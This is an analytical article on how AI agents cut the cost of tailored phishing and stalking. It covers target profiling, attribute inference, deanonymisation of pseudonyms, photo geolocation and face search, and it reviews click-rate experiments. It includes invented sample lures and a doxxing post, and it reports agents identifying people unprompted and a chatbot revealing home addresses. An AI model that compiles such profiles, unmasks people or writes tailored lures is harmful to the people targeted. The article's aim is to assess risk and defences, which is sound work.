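# AI-personalised phishing and stalking: costs, evidence, defences and law

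## Phishing, stalking and why tailored attacks used to be expensive

In phishing, someone sends an email, text or chat message under a false identity to make the recipient click a link, log in to a fake site, pay money or reveal something private. In its glossary, NIST, the US standards agency, describes the sender as posing as "a legitimate business or reputable person". In AI-personalised phishing, software built on generative AI looks up facts about one person and writes a message based on them. A stalker can use the same software to frighten, follow or control someone. Phishing and stalking are both older than this software, but for most of the internet's history, tailored attacks took a lot of human time. An economic theory from around 2010 explains fairly well who received them.

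### The kinds of message

Generic phishing reaches every recipient in the same words. An invented example:

> We missed you today. To rebook your parcel, pay the £1.99 redelivery fee at the link below within 24 hours.

The sender knows nothing about the people on the list and counts on some of them waiting for a parcel. Spear phishing, by contrast, uses facts about one recipient:

> Hi Maria, good to see you at the allotment meeting on Tuesday. Tom asked me to send round the new plot rents. Could you check yours at the link before Friday?

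To write that message, the sender needs to know that Maria has an allotment, that the society met on Tuesday and that Tom sits on its committee. Such facts often come from open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is information about a person that anyone can gather from public sources such as social media, an employer's website, a club newsletter or a news story. A methodical attacker writes the message from a target profile, a short summary of who Maria is and whom she knows.

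Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, distinguish three degrees of tailoring: messages with little or no personalisation, "semi-personalized" messages that reflect where someone works or studies, and "hyper-personalized" messages that draw on the person's latest projects, particular interests and acquaintances. Hyper-personalisation costs more because it takes a separate search for each person, while one staff page can supply the details needed to semi-personalise messages for a whole department.

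Cyberstalking is repeated unwanted conduct by electronic means that causes fear or serious distress. Definitions turn on the pattern and on its having a single object: ICASA's *Cyberstalking Facts* (2026), a fact sheet from a US coalition against sexual assault, has "a course of conduct directed at a specific person". The individual message may look harmless to anyone else. Suppose this is the fortieth in a month, from an account the recipient has never seen before:

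> You've changed your running route. The old one was prettier.

Doxxing means publishing someone's private details, such as a home address, without consent. The audience is usually other people, whom the poster invites, openly or by implication, to do something with the information:

> Since so many of you have asked where Daniel lives: 12 Orchard Close, the one with the green door. He's home by six.

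Doxxing can happen on its own, as when strangers turn on someone after a public quarrel, or as part of a stalking campaign. SPARC's *Technology-Facilitated Stalking*, a fact sheet from a US resource centre on stalking, says 16% of stalking victims report being doxxed. Stalkers have also long disguised the sender of a message, which is the basic trick in phishing. In the same fact sheet, 21% of victims report calls, texts or emails from the stalker that appeared to come from someone else.

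### What a language model does, and what search adds

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a passage continues, a fragment at a time. With enough training, it can summarise a document, answer a question or draft an email in whatever tone and language the user asks for. On its own, it can use only what the user types and what it retained from training, which includes little or nothing about most private individuals. It could write Maria's email but could not find out about the allotment. A developer can remove this limit by connecting the model to a search engine and a browser and letting it work in steps. It runs a search, reads the results, opens a promising page, and uses what it finds there to choose the next search. Developers call such a system an agent. The agent Heiding and colleagues built for their experiment usually stopped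 after two to five sources and produced a profile, from which a language model wrote the email, so nobody had to read the pages or write to the target.

### Scalable and targeted attacks

When Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), close to two billion people were using the internet. Most were careless about security, but only a small fraction came to harm each year. Herley tried to explain this by looking at how an attacker's costs grow.

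In a scalable attack, the cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked, so attacking twice as many costs well under twice as much. According to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010), a report of Herley's conference talk, once the equipment is in place, sending ten million phishing emails costs barely more than sending five million. Herley said an attacker in that position will "attack everyone as often as possible". In a targeted attack, each person takes separate effort, so attacking twice as many costs twice as much. Spear phishing that uses information about the recipient is targeted, as Herley noted in a later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, and so is guessing someone's password from their football team.

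The reward from either attack is N × Y × V, where N is the number of people attacked, Y is the yield (the share who succumb) and V is the average value extracted from each victim. Herley uses the example of a real spam campaign of 350 million emails that brought in about $2,800. If the spammer only broke even, the campaign also cost $2,800. With the same budget, a targeted attacker who puts one hour of minimum-wage work into each person reaches 386 people, while the spammer reaches roughly 900,000 times as many.

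Herley cites an experiment by Jagatic and colleagues in which 16% of recipients fell for generic phishing and 72% for spear phishing. That 4.5-fold gain does little against a deficit in the hundreds of thousands. But bulk spam in the wild does far worse than 16%. One campaign Herley mentions succeeded with about eight recipients in every hundred million, and compared with that, a skilled attacker might recover a good deal of the deficit through higher yield. Herley allows for this but saw little evidence of anyone managing it. Mass attackers also flood the market with stolen passwords and hijacked computers, which lowers prices while an hour of the targeted attacker's work costs the same as before.

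The spammer could not profitably add tailoring to the mass mailing either. The campaign earned less than a thousandth of a cent per email. Even if personal details multiplied its success by 4.5, they would pay for themselves only if they cost less than three thousandths of a cent per recipient, which is too little to cover any human attention.

The only variable left to the targeted attacker is V, the value of each victim. That value has to be concentrated in a few people, because if everyone is worth about the same, selecting victims works no better than picking at random. It also has to be visible from outside, or the attacker cannot tell whom to pick. Wealth and fame meet both conditions, since a few people have enormous amounts and many of them are widely known. But the same concentration puts nearly everyone else below the average. By Herley's figure, fewer than 2% of people in the United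 States have above-average wealth, so an attacker who needs better-than-average victims has no reason to spend time on the rest. Herley therefore concludes that "most users never experience most attacks."

Visibility is the harder condition to meet. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley supposes that one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and that the attacker breaks even if one attempt in 20 pays. The attacker then needs an outward sign that is 500 times more common among worthwhile targets than among everyone else. By comparison, a mammogram is about 14.5 times more likely to be positive for a woman with breast cancer than for a woman without it, even though medicine has had decades and millions of cases to improve the test.

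### A million dogs' names

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) examines the same puzzle by looking at careless users. It cites a survey in which 20% of users had chosen a pet's name or a significant date as a password, along with estimates that criminals hijack the accounts of fewer than 5% of users in a year. If security were only as good as its weakest link, as textbooks said, users with such passwords should have had their accounts hijacked constantly.

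A dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than those names are worth. Florêncio and Herley suppose that 1% of people use their dog's name as their bank password, and that software can discover the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. Multiplying these rates gives one open account per million people attacked. If that account holds $100, the attacker earns a hundredth of a cent for each person researched. The trick is also obvious, so other criminals will try it. If a hundred of them do, they will all get into the same few accounts, and each can expect a hundredth of the takings.

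An attacker cannot tell in advance who has used their dog's name as a password, so an attack has to pay on average across the whole population. It fails on so many people that it loses money, and this protects the people whose passwords are bad. Florêncio and Herley observe that users can all be careless, provided they are "sloppy in different ways".

The percentages are round numbers chosen for illustration, and the theory is consistent with a lot of fraud. It predicts only that most people will receive just cheap, identical messages, while a few conspicuous targets will also receive tailored ones that take much more work.

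### When a tailored message costs cents

Traditionally, an attacker could "go deep, or go wide, but not both", as Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) put it in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. They expect language models to make both possible, because a model can adapt to each victim without a person doing the work. Tailored attacks have certainly become cheaper. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes per target to do the research and writing by hand, while the automated version cost roughly four cents. In *AI Goes Phishing*, the Berlin research institute BIFOLD describes a larger experiment and puts the automated cost at about three cents.

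Spear phishing is still not, strictly speaking, a scalable attack in Herley's sense, because targeting twice as many people costs twice as much. But the $2,800 that once paid for 386 hours of work would now pay for 70,000 tailored emails, leaving aside the cost of building the software. The spammer would reach about 5,000 times as many people as the spear phisher, down from about 900,000 times, and better yield and somewhat more valuable victims might plausibly close that gap. Tailoring ordinary bulk spam would still not be worthwhile, because four cents per email is more than a thousand times what the spammer in Herley's example could afford.

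The dog's-name attack still loses money at the new price, because targeting a million people at four cents each costs $40,000 and yields one account with $100 in it. But it is probably the wrong attack to worry about, since it relies on the same kind of fact about everyone and fails against anyone who lacks it. An agent can use whatever each person has made public, writing to one about an allotment and to another about a conference talk. The fact that people are careless in different ways protects them much less against this kind of attack.

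The cost of an attacker's time used to protect some people from tailored attacks, but researching and writing to one of them now costs a few cents. What happens to them now also depends on whether the messages work and whether someone can turn a click or a password into money. Herley considered this last step the real bottleneck in much of cybercrime. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, and thieves who want to keep the money need accomplices to move it on.

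### Why stalking needs separate treatment

None of these calculations was designed for stalking. Florêncio and Herley assume that attacker and victim are strangers and that "revenge, jealousy, curiosity and emotion play no role". Carlini and colleagues consider only attackers who want money. Heiding and colleagues do the same in their economic analysis, which excludes attacks meant to disrupt, such as the 2016 spear phishing of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign.

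A stalker has chosen a single victim before sending the first message, so he or she doesn't need to search a crowd for valuable targets or turn the attack into money. In ICASA's figures, 67% of survivors know the person stalking them, so many stalkers start with facts that a fraudster would have to look up. Spending 34 minutes per target is impractical for a fraudster with a million targets, but it matters little to a former partner who already spends every evening on one person. If cheap AI makes stalking worse, it will do so more by increasing what a stalker can find out about a victim and do to them than by widening the stalker's reach.

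Someone targeted individually also loses the protection of being one of many potential victims. Florêncio and Herley say that even slight weaknesses matter against an attacker who is after one particular user, and that the victim cannot neglect any defence. A dog's name is a tolerable password against strangers because so few of them could profit from guessing it, but a former partner knows the name and needs to get into only one account.

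## Collecting and inferring facts about a person

An attacker usually starts with only the target's name, or an email address copied from a staff page. To build a target profile, software has to work out which pages are about the target and which are about someone else with the same name. Most of the facts it finds were already public, and companies sell some of them. A model can also infer facts that nobody published, such as roughly what the target earns or which pseudonymous account is theirs. Inferred facts are harder to get right, and researchers have mostly tested these inferences on people who are easy to identify.

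### From an email address to a profile

The experiment behind BIFOLD's estimate of three cents per email used a simple process. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues started with the 7,741 employees of a German university. Their software searched the web for each email address and downloaded the first five results. Language models then picked out the passages about the address's owner and merged them into a short profile, giving more weight to pages that contained the address than to pages with only a matching name.

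The search found public information for 4,010 of the 7,741, or 51.8%. The software skipped sites that are hard to scrape, such as LinkedIn and Facebook, so a more determined attacker would have found more. But universities publish staff directories, which many employers don't, so the search might find less about people who work elsewhere.

Heiding and colleagues graded the profiles that their own agent wrote. They rated 88% as accurate and sufficient and 8% as thin, while 4% described the wrong person. Only 51 people were in the groups that received AI-written emails, so 4% is one or two people. These results are probably close to the best case, because the volunteers had stated their affiliation and field when they signed up, which made even people with common names easy to find.

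A profile can also mix details from two people, which is a milder form of the wrong-person error. Czybik and colleagues saw some of this mixing among staff with similar names. They also read every email before sending it and removed four for inappropriate content, which they suspected the model had made up. The more text the model had to condense, the less of the original wording the profile kept. That may be ordinary paraphrase, but it also leaves room for lost details and speculation.

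The model invents many details later, when it writes the message. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) collected posts from 200 public Instagram accounts and found that 10 to 15 posts per person were enough, since later ones added little. The profiles contained eight or nine names of things such as people, places and organisations. The emails contained between 17 and 50, most of them fabricated, and only one or two details came from the target's own life. The researchers never sent these emails. Invented details can be useful to an attacker, because a fictitious conference needs a fictitious organiser, but they are a fault when the email mentions a colleague the recipient doesn't have.

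### How much a search can find

In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of each fact separately. Their agent starts with a person's full name and affiliation, then builds a profile, correcting earlier entries when it finds better evidence. They ran it on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, and had human experts research the same people.

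| Who did the research | Facts per person | Share correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |

The Gemini version cost less than $3 per person. It was slightly slower than the experts and found six times as many facts, but six or seven facts per person were false. The experts took 18 minutes, close to the 23 minutes that Heiding and colleagues needed for manual research, although they timed themselves on only four targets.

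The agent depended almost entirely on the web. When Chen and colleagues asked five models about the same scientists without giving them a search tool, four got no facts right and the fifth got 7% right.

In a second test, the agent profiled 30 volunteers from various occupations. It found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of what it found about them. Half of the participants across the two tests were academics, who leave long public records, so the agent would probably find fewer facts about most people.

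A phisher needs only one or two facts to personalise an email, so most of a 68-fact profile would be more useful to a stalker. In Czybik and colleagues' experiment, the people with the longest profiles were the least likely to click.

### Addresses that were already for sale

A data broker is a company that collects and sells personal data about people with whom it has no direct relationship. In the United States, people-search sites use such data to offer home addresses, phone numbers and relatives' names, free or for a few dollars. Stalkers could buy addresses long before language models existed. A chatbot with web search makes finding an address easier, because the user doesn't need to know that such sites exist or to compare several listings for people with the same name.

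In December 2025, reporters at the news site Futurism entered the names of private individuals into Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok gave current home addresses for some of them, though other answers were out of date. The addresses were probably already on people-search sites, in which case a patient stranger could have found them without Grok.

A chatbot can also reveal personal details that someone has tried to remove. Chen and colleagues examined complaints about AI search tools on social media, including a case where a tool had compiled information about students. They found that such tools often kept showing personal details, including phone numbers, after people had deleted the original posts.

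### Facts that nobody stated

Attribute inference means deducing facts that a person never stated from what that person posted. Suppose someone writes these three posts under a pseudonym:

> Marked sixty prelims this weekend. My own kids have gone feral.

> Trams off again, so I walked home along the Water of Leith.

> I was ten when the Berlin Wall came down and I still remember Dad crying at the telly.

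The writer doesn't mention a job, a city or an age, but the details give clues to all three. "Prelims" is what Scottish schools call mock exams, so the writer is probably a teacher. The Water of Leith runs through Edinburgh, which has trams, so the writer probably lives there. The Wall fell in November 1989, so the writer was born in 1978 or 1979. Teachers' pay scales are public, so a reader can also estimate the writer's income. Any attentive reader from Edinburgh could work this out, but few would do it for a thousand strangers.

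The first thorough test was by Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*. They took 520 Reddit profiles and had people label each one with eight attributes, including age, occupation, location and income. GPT-4's first guess matched the human labels 84.6% of the time, according to *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field. The labels were themselves based largely on what people had posted. The survey also notes that people can make the same inferences, so the model's advantage is speed.

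In 2025, Du and colleagues reported 85–92% accuracy for AutoProfiler, a system in which several agents share the work. They used different data from the earlier test of GPT-4, now an old model, so the figures don't show how much models improved in between.

An agent can infer more by combining sources than by reading one person's posts. One of Chen and colleagues' volunteers had a public account about food. Posts on working days carried location tags from cafés near an office in one city, and weekend posts came from another city. From this the agent worked out the volunteer's weekly travel and the location of the family home, and it estimated the volunteer's wealth from the restaurants. The volunteer confirmed all of it. This is a single case, which the researchers picked as an illustration, but no data broker's address listing contains this kind of information, which a stalker could use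 to work out when someone will be out as well as where they live.

An attacker can check a stated fact against the page it came from, but an inferred fact comes only with the model's reasoning, so a plausible mistake looks the same as a correct answer.

### Putting a name to a pseudonym

Deanonymisation means linking a pseudonymous account to a real identity. It works because a few ordinary facts, taken together, describe very few people. For example, Edinburgh has thousands of teachers, but far fewer who were born in 1979 and keep bees. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that postcode, gender and date of birth were enough to single out 87% of the US population.

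Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an agent could identify people from their forum posts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so that they could check the agent's answers. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and links. The agent then searched the web for the person described. It named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no name for the rest. Its recall (the share of all users it named correctly) was 67%, and its precision (the share of its answers that were correct) was 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

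The sample makes the method look more effective than it generally is, because people who link a forum account to LinkedIn aren't trying to hide and have probably written freely about jobs and places for years. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. They expect precision to hold up better than recall, because a cautious system should decline to answer when it has little evidence.

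They also tried matching in bulk, which suits an attacker who already has a list of names. They searched about 89,000 Hacker News users for the accounts that matched 987 LinkedIn profiles. Software first shortlisted the accounts with the most similar summaries, and a language model then compared the candidates. With the threshold set so that 99% of the matches it returned were correct, the method found 45% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical technique.

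People who write less about themselves are safer. Researchers split each Reddit user's film discussions into two artificial accounts and tried to rejoin them using only opinions about films. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of users who had mentioned just one film in both halves and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

In these tests every account had a match waiting to be found. In real life the owner may not be on the attacker's list at all, and every such account is a chance to accuse a stranger. Lermen and colleagues express this as

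Precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of accounts that have a match on the list. T is the share of those accounts that the system matches correctly, and M the share that it matches to the wrong person. F is the share of accounts without a match to which it assigns somebody anyway. When π is small, the last term dominates and even a low F ruins the result. Herley's attacker had the same trouble picking out the few people worth attacking.

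The researchers estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method would still find 9% of the matchable accounts at 90% precision. Under the formula, that requires F to be at most about one in a million. They tested the method on 5,000 accounts without a match, far too few to establish an error rate that low, so the estimate is best read as a conjecture.

A newer test, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), shows more clearly where the agents fail. Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews about work, each based on a real person who had answered questions publicly on Reddit and linked to a web page. They removed the names and asked models to identify the person. The best five set-ups succeeded 47–48% of the time. The main difficulty was finding the right page. Once the person's name appeared in the search results, nearly every model picked it out in more than 88% of cases.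 Three models that anyone can download also named 15–28% of the people without searching, using what they had retained from training. That is much higher than Chen and colleagues' near-zero result, but the tasks and models differ, and many of the people in these interviews had larger public profiles.

Deleting names from a text gives limited protection. Wen and Li took 143 interviews in which at least one model had already identified the person, and used standard software to mask names and places. At least one model still identified the person in 85% of them. A job, a project and a period of years can be enough to identify someone.

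Results on real interviews are much lower. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published 1,250 redacted interviews with professionals about their use of AI. Wen and Li tried to identify the interviewees and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. They used a small model for at least part of this search, so a stronger one might do better. Lermen and colleagues believe they identified nine of 33 scientists from the same collection who had described their past research, but published papers make scientists unusually easy to trace. For most people who have said little about themselves, 3.4% is probably a better guide than 48%.

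Wrong answers matter more here than in phishing, where a misdirected email costs a few cents. The model may name an innocent person, and someone angry enough to unmask an anonymous critic may not check. The models' confidence ratings help separate correct names from wrong ones. For six of the set-ups, Wen and Li found that 18–45% of all the names offered were correct, compared with 89–97% of those marked as high-confidence.

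In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents sometimes linked records to real people even when their tasks contained no request to identify anyone. The agents did so more often when asked.

### Where a photograph was taken

Cameras save hidden data in some photographs, and this sometimes includes the location. In Chen and colleagues' study, 7 of the 49 images the agent collected still had such data, though not always a location. Without a location, someone has to work from what is visible in the photograph. In 2019 a stalker in Japan found where the singer Ena Matsuoka lived with the help of a reflection in her eyes in a selfie. That took patience and some skill, and the question is how much of either a model can replace.

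Early results on geolocating photographs with AI depended heavily on the type of image. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models and found 61% accuracy on images resembling social media posts, but poor results on generic street views.

For *Doxing via the Lens* (2025), Luo, Lu and colleagues took 500 photographs in California, including selfies and pictures of private homes. They counted a model's guess at the location as precise if it fell within 564 metres, the radius that California's privacy law uses. With three guesses per photo, GPT-5 made a precise guess for 22% of the photos. The models were on average about twice as accurate as 268 untrained people recruited online. The models did worse on pictures of homes than on pictures of people in public places. They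 did worse still when the clue was a reflection, as it was in Matsuoka's case, and got only 4% of those right on the first guess.

For *Not Where You Think* (2026), Shi, Xiao and colleagues assembled 525 outdoor photographs from around the world, with no landmarks or other direct clues to the location. Gemini 3 Flash placed 26% of them within a kilometre and 58% within 25 kilometres, at about 17 cents per image. That is 67 cents for each photo placed within a kilometre, although the attacker doesn't know which ones those are. The model mostly used vegetation, terrain and the general look of a place to find the region, and relied more on small, distinctive details to get within a kilometre.

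Locating a photo to within a kilometre still only identifies a neighbourhood, which in a city is home to thousands of people. But Shi and colleagues gave the model only the picture. A real attacker would often have the caption and the rest of the account, and a former partner may already know which town the victim has moved to. Several photos taken from the same window would also narrow the location. The test therefore probably understates what someone who knows the victim could find out, while a stranger with one holiday photo would do no better than these figures. The test also contains no indoor photographs.

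### From a face to a name

Chen and colleagues' agent found a correct photograph for 60% of the volunteers in their second test, starting from the name. Face search starts from a photograph instead. The software converts the face into a list of numbers, compares it with faces in images gathered from the web, and returns the pages where similar ones appear. Some of these services are open to anyone who pays. The search can return a lookalike, and this risk grows with the size of the collection because a larger one contains more people who resemble the person in the photograph.

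In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected a face search service to commercially available glasses with a built-in camera. A language model extracted a name from the pages the search returned, and people-search sites supplied details such as a home address. In a video, the students approached strangers and addressed them as if they had met before. They did not release the software. The video can't show how often the system finds nobody or the wrong person. The system would also find little about someone with no photographs online.

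Most of what the students' system displayed was already available to anyone who knew the person's name. A stranger on a train normally doesn't know the name, but the face search supplied it.

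## How well AI-written tailored messages work against human-written ones

Two groups of researchers have sent AI-tailored and human-written phishing emails to real inboxes and counted the clicks. Heiding and colleagues found that a language model's emails did as well as an email written by experts. Czybik and colleagues found that a researcher's emails drew more than twice as many clicks as a model's. AI-tailored emails beat generic ones in both experiments, though the true advantage is probably smaller than the headline figures. Neither group tried to collect passwords or money, so the results only measure how many people opened a link.

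### A tie among 101 volunteers

In 2024, Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offering a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. They randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups.

| Email | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generic spam | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| One text written by human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| Tailored by AI | 14 of 26 | 54% |
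| Tailored by AI, then checked by people | 14 of 25 | 56% |

For the two AI groups, an agent running on GPT-4o researched each person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the email. In the last group, two of the researchers could correct the profile or the text before the email went out. They corrected 8% of the profiles and 48% of the texts, usually changing only a word or two, so the two groups received very similar emails. In each group, 14 people clicked.

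The 54% for both experts and AI looks like evidence that AI can tailor emails as well as a skilled person. But the experts didn't tailor their email to anyone individually. They wrote one text and sent it to the whole group, addressing each recipient by name. It appeared to come from an eminent researcher at a top university who had a few places left on a cross-disciplinary project. An invented email of the same kind:

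> Dear Priya, I'm putting together a small team from several departments for a project this autumn, and a few student places are still open. The topics are listed here. Could you let me know by Friday if one of them suits you?

The human expert's email would suit nearly any student. The researchers classify it as semi-personalised and doubt that it would work on a more varied audience. The experiment therefore compares individually tailored AI emails with a single human-written email that was well suited to the audience, and the individual tailoring brought no measurable gain with these students. The volunteers did notice the tailoring, however. When the researchers asked for reasons, about 40% of the answers from the AI groups mentioned personal details as grounds for trusting the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group.

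A formatting mistake makes the comparison harder to interpret. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link extended past the intended words to cover the remaining 25 words of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who received the email as designed. Heiding and colleagues suggest that the large block of linked text may have caught people's attention, or that the mistake made the sender seem more human. They also note that the difference may be due to chance. If the mistake attracted clicks, the AI emails would have outperformed a correctly formatted expert email, but 13 people are too few to tell.

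The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect large effects, and the gap between generic spam and the other emails is too big to attribute to chance. But the groups are small for comparing AI with experts, and showing that the two work equally well would take much more data. With 24 and 26 people, the results are compatible with a true click rate for the AI emails anywhere from 25 percentage points below the experts' to 25 points above it.

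Some of the gap between 12% and 54% probably also came from the expert email's better offer rather than from tailoring. The generic email was real spam advertising a research workshop that charged a fee. The researchers toned it down until email programs stopped blocking it. The expert email offered a place on a research project.

The volunteers had also agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" based on what they had written at sign-up. The researchers didn't mention phishing or say they would track clicks. People expecting personalised emails from strangers have less reason to wonder why one has arrived, so an attacker writing to people who hadn't signed up for anything would probably get a click rate far below 54%.

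### An experiment on a whole university

Czybik and colleagues didn't rely on volunteers. They ran their experiment as part of the compulsory phishing training at TU Braunschweig, the German university whose 7,741 employees they had looked up online, and nobody could opt out. The employees received one of four kinds of email:

- The human-written generic email asked recipients to change their password for the university's file-sharing service.
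- The AI-written generic email, by GPT-4o, invited them to a short survey on communication within the university.
- The AI-tailored emails mostly contained conference invitations, seminar announcements and offers to collaborate, chosen to suit the recipient's profile.
- The human-tailored emails covered similar topics. A senior researcher spent five minutes reading about each of 100 randomly chosen people and two minutes writing to them.

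The published click rates are 24.2% for human-tailored emails, 10.0% for AI-tailored emails, 4.1% for the generic email written by a human and 3.7% for the generic email written by AI.

These rates are much lower than in the volunteer experiment, and the set-up explains much of the difference. A week before the first emails went out, the university told all staff that a phishing exercise was coming, sent them training material and asked them to delete anything suspicious. In an earlier experiment, Baillon and colleagues found that people click more when nobody has warned them.

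Czybik and colleagues also ran small models on their own hardware, partly for privacy and partly because a cautious attacker might avoid online services. The model that wrote the tailored emails had 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the one that picked out facts from web pages had only three billion. In a small trial with consenting people, ChatGPT produced better profiles, but the researchers didn't measure whether these led to more clicks.

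The university's spam filter let all the emails through because the researchers had put their server on its list of trusted senders. This favoured the attacker but probably made little difference, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

Czybik and colleagues therefore regard 10% as a lower bound on the click rate an attacker could achieve, which is reasonable. It is less clear that the advantage of tailored over generic emails would also grow without the warning. The password email closely resembled messages from the university's earlier training, so the warning and the training may have reduced clicks on it more than on a conference invitation.

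### Does tailoring triple the click rate?

Czybik and colleagues say AI tailoring "almost triples" the click rate, raising it by a factor of 2.74. That factor is the click rate for all tailored emails, including those the researcher wrote, divided by the rate for all generic emails. It therefore mixes AI-written and human-written emails, but a more serious problem is that the tailored and generic emails mostly went to different kinds of people.

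Tailoring an email requires information about the recipient, so all the tailored emails went to the 4,010 employees with public information online. The other 3,731 could only receive generic emails, and they made up most of the generic group. If people without public information click less often whatever email they get, the comparison makes tailoring look more effective than it is.

The researchers anticipated this and sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen employees who did have public information. The breakdown is in an appendix. Counting only emails that arrived, it gives these results:

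| Email | Staff without public information | Staff with public information |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 65 of 1,635 (4.0%) | 14 of 283 (4.9%) |
| Generic, AI-written | 47 of 1,471 (3.2%) | 18 of 264 (6.8%) |
| AI-tailored | None sent | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) |
| Human-tailored | None sent | 24 of 99 (24.2%) |

The AI-tailored rate is 10.4% here because the published 10.0% includes emails that never arrived, while the published generic rates leave them out.

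The right-hand column compares similar people. In this group, AI-tailored emails drew 2.1 times as many clicks as the human-written generic email and 1.5 times as many as the AI-written generic email. The two generic emails together had a click rate of 5.9%. AI tailoring nearly doubled that rate (1.8 times), so "almost triples" overstates the effect.

The ratio of 1.8 is uncertain because it depends on just 32 clicks on generic emails. The data are consistent with ratios from about 1.25 to 2.5. The comparison with the AI-written generic email is even weaker, since chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in 15. That comparison is arguably the best test of tailoring because AI wrote both kinds of email, although a survey and a conference invitation also differ in appeal.

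In earlier training exercises at the same university, in 2024, generic password emails drew clicks from 5.3% of scientific staff and 7.0% of other staff. The 10.4% rate is again about one and a half to two times as high.

Staff without public information probably clicked less in part because some of their addresses were no longer in use. Delivery failed for 17% of the emails sent to this group, compared with 4% of the AI-tailored emails, which suggests that the list contained many old accounts. Emails sent to an abandoned mailbox that still accepts messages count as delivered but never produce a click.

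The researcher's tailored emails did about four times as well as the generic ones among comparable staff, close to the 4.5-fold gain in the experiment by Jagatic and colleagues that Herley used in his calculations. Tailoring can evidently make emails much more than twice as effective, but the small models in this experiment achieved only part of that gain.

### Why the longest profiles drew the fewest clicks

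Czybik and colleagues expected more public information to make emails more convincing. They sorted the staff into three groups of about equal size by profile length. AI-tailored emails drew clicks from 12.7% of people with short profiles and 12.1% of those with medium ones, but only 6.3% of those with long ones (more than roughly 500 words).

They attribute this to how the models handled the text. When a model has only a few facts about someone, it tends to repeat them, so a beekeeper with one web page gets an email about bees. With more material, it paraphrases, drops details and becomes more general, so a professor with five pages of projects, committees and prizes may get an email about "innovative interdisciplinary research".

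The researchers support this explanation with three measurements. As mentioned earlier, longer profiles lost some of their original wording. Emails to people with long profiles also reused slightly less of the profile, and the emails' most frequent words overlapped less with the profile's.

The pattern is real, but probably too weak to explain a halving of the click rate. Typically, 17% of the words in a long profile reappeared in the email, compared with 18% for other profiles. On the first measure, medium profiles were closer to long ones than to short ones, yet people with medium profiles clicked almost as often as those with short ones.

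The recipients may also have been different. University staff with long public profiles are likely to include many established academics, who get many dubious conference invitations and may have learned to ignore them. Staff with long profiles don't seem to be more careful in general, because 5.5% of them clicked on generic emails, compared with 6.0% of the other staff with public information. But their response to an email about a password reset or a staff survey doesn't show how they would react to an unexpected invitation to speak abroad.

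Tailoring hardly helped with this group, whose click rate was 6.3% for tailored emails and 5.5% for generic ones. Among people with short or medium profiles, tailoring roughly doubled the rate, from 6.0% to 12.4%.

The researcher's emails might have helped to separate the two explanations. If they had also done badly with well-documented people, the recipients would be the more likely cause. But Czybik and colleagues give only the overall result for those emails, and 24 clicks would be too few to divide three ways anyway. A stronger model would probably lose less detail when condensing a long profile, so the drop may partly reflect the models used in the study, and it would be unwise to conclude that publishing more about oneself offers protection.

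### Why the two experiments disagree

In one experiment, AI and human emails had the same success rate, 54%. In a larger experiment, the rate was 24.2% for human-tailored emails and 10.4% for AI emails. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even though only 99 emails were human-tailored, because their true success rate is probably between about 17% and 34%, which is above the AI emails' 10.4%.

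The strength of the models is one likely reason. Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the leading commercial models in 2024, and spent a lot of time refining its instructions. Their agent could also keep searching until it had enough material. Czybik and colleagues used much smaller models, gave them the first five search results and avoided extensive tuning.

The human writers also did different jobs in the two experiments. In the German experiment, a researcher read about each person and wrote a separate email, using the same public information and false senders as the model. In the volunteer experiment, the experts wrote a single text for everyone. Only the German experiment therefore tests whether AI can tailor an email as well as a person can, and the small models it used could not. The volunteer experiment shows that a stronger model could roughly match a good text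 written for a whole group.

The difference in overall click rates probably has more to do with who the participants were than with whether AI or humans wrote the emails. One group had signed up for personalised emails, while the other had just received instructions to delete suspicious ones. But recruitment could also have hidden a difference between the emails in the volunteer experiment. If many of the volunteers would have opened any plausible offer about their studies, an excellent email had little chance of doing better than a good one.

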